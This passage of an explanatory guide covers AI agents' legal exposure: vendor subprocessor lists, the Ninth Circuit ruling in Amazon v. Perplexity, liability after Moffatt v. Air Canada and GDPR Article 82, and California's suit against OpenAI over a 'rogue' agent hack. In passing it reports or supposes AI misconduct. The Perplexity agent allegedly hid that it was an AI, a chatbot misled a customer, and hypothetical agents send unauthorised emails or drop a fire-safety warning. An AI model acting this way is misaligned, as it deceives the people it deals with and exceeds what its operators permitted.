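Many software vendors meet the duty to announce other processors by publishing a list of them, usually under the name "subprocessors". Each entry normally gives a company, its purpose and the country where it works. An operator can use these lists to find AI features that a product's labels don't reveal. The entries below are invented, for a help-desk product that the retailer might use:

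| Entry in the list | What the retailer can infer |
| :- | :- |
| A model provider, for "drafting and summarising replies" | The product sends some ticket text to that provider's model |
| A cloud company, for "hosting" | The product may also use models that the cloud company offers |
| An analytics company, for "product improvement" | A model may be involved, and the retailer should ask |

The first entry is the most informative, but it doesn't identify which buttons call the model or show whether the feature is on for the retailer's account. The lists also omit some models, because a vendor that runs its own model on its own machines has no other processor to declare. Google, for example, wouldn't need to list an outside model provider for the AI function in Sheets if the function uses only Google's own models.

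Notices of changes to a list can be more useful than the list itself. If a vendor announces that it is adding a model provider, the retailer can switch off the feature, object, or update its agent's instructions before the change takes effect. A company that subscribes to these notices for every product its agent uses gets advance warning of some changes that a yearly review of tools would miss.

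### Services that refuse agents

Services also restrict agents for their own reasons, as GitHub and Cursor do in their terms. In August 2026, a US appeals court considered whether an unwelcome agent can also break the law against unauthorised computer access.

Amazon sued Perplexity over the Assistant, an AI agent in Perplexity's Comet browser. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains, the Assistant used customers' password-protected Amazon accounts to browse and buy at their request. Amazon alleged that the Assistant did this without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms, and that this violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. It found that Amazon would probably win because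 Amazon hadn't authorised the access, even though its customers had.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction on August 4. Its reasoning depended on how the Assistant works. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarises the holding as being that, on these facts, the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website for the purposes of the CFAA.

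The ruling is narrow and concerns a preliminary injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that other legal issues could still cause trouble for Perplexity. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision deprives website owners of control, according to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*.

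The reasoning fits the retailer's own agent better than a hosted one. If the agent runs in a browser on the retailer's computer, the retailer is probably the party that accesses the site. If the retailer asks a hosted agent to log in to a supplier's website, the vendor's servers may contact the supplier's servers directly. In that case, the vendor couldn't rely on the fact that helped Perplexity.

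After the decision, Amazon and other services can still prohibit agents in their terms, close accounts, and try to detect and block agents. But their claim under the CFAA is weaker when the agent works through the user's own computer, so contract terms and technical blocks matter more. Neither is a reliable way for an operator to enforce its own ban, because a service that welcomes agents has no reason to block the operator's agent.

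### Liability for a delegated task

A person who is harmed will usually seek compensation first from the company whose agent delegated the work. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. An operator that blamed its agent for an unauthorised email would probably also fail.

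Suppose the translation company omits the sentence about the heater that caught fire, and another heater later burns a customer's kitchen. The customer would probably sue the retailer, which sold the heater and had received the warning. The retailer could then try to recover its loss from Feedback Analyst's owner. But standard software terms commonly cap such claims at roughly the price paid for the service, so a retailer that paid $20 for a report might recover only $20. The retailer would then bear nearly all the cost of its decision to delegate.

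Data protection law divides the cost differently. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim compensation for harm caused by unlawful use of their data. If the retailer and a vendor are both responsible, a customer can recover the full amount from either one, and the one that pays can then claim the other's share from it. The retailer can't avoid this by showing that it never meant to involve the vendor.

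Developers may be liable too. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the Hugging Face incident. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state argues the incident was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards. The state also calls the company a public nuisance and wants it to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

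OpenAI both developed and operated those agents, so the case may not show how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and a retailer that uses its model. If the model broke a clear ban from the retailer, the retailer would have a better argument that the model was at fault. If the ban was vague, the developer could reply that the agent did nothing its instructions forbade.
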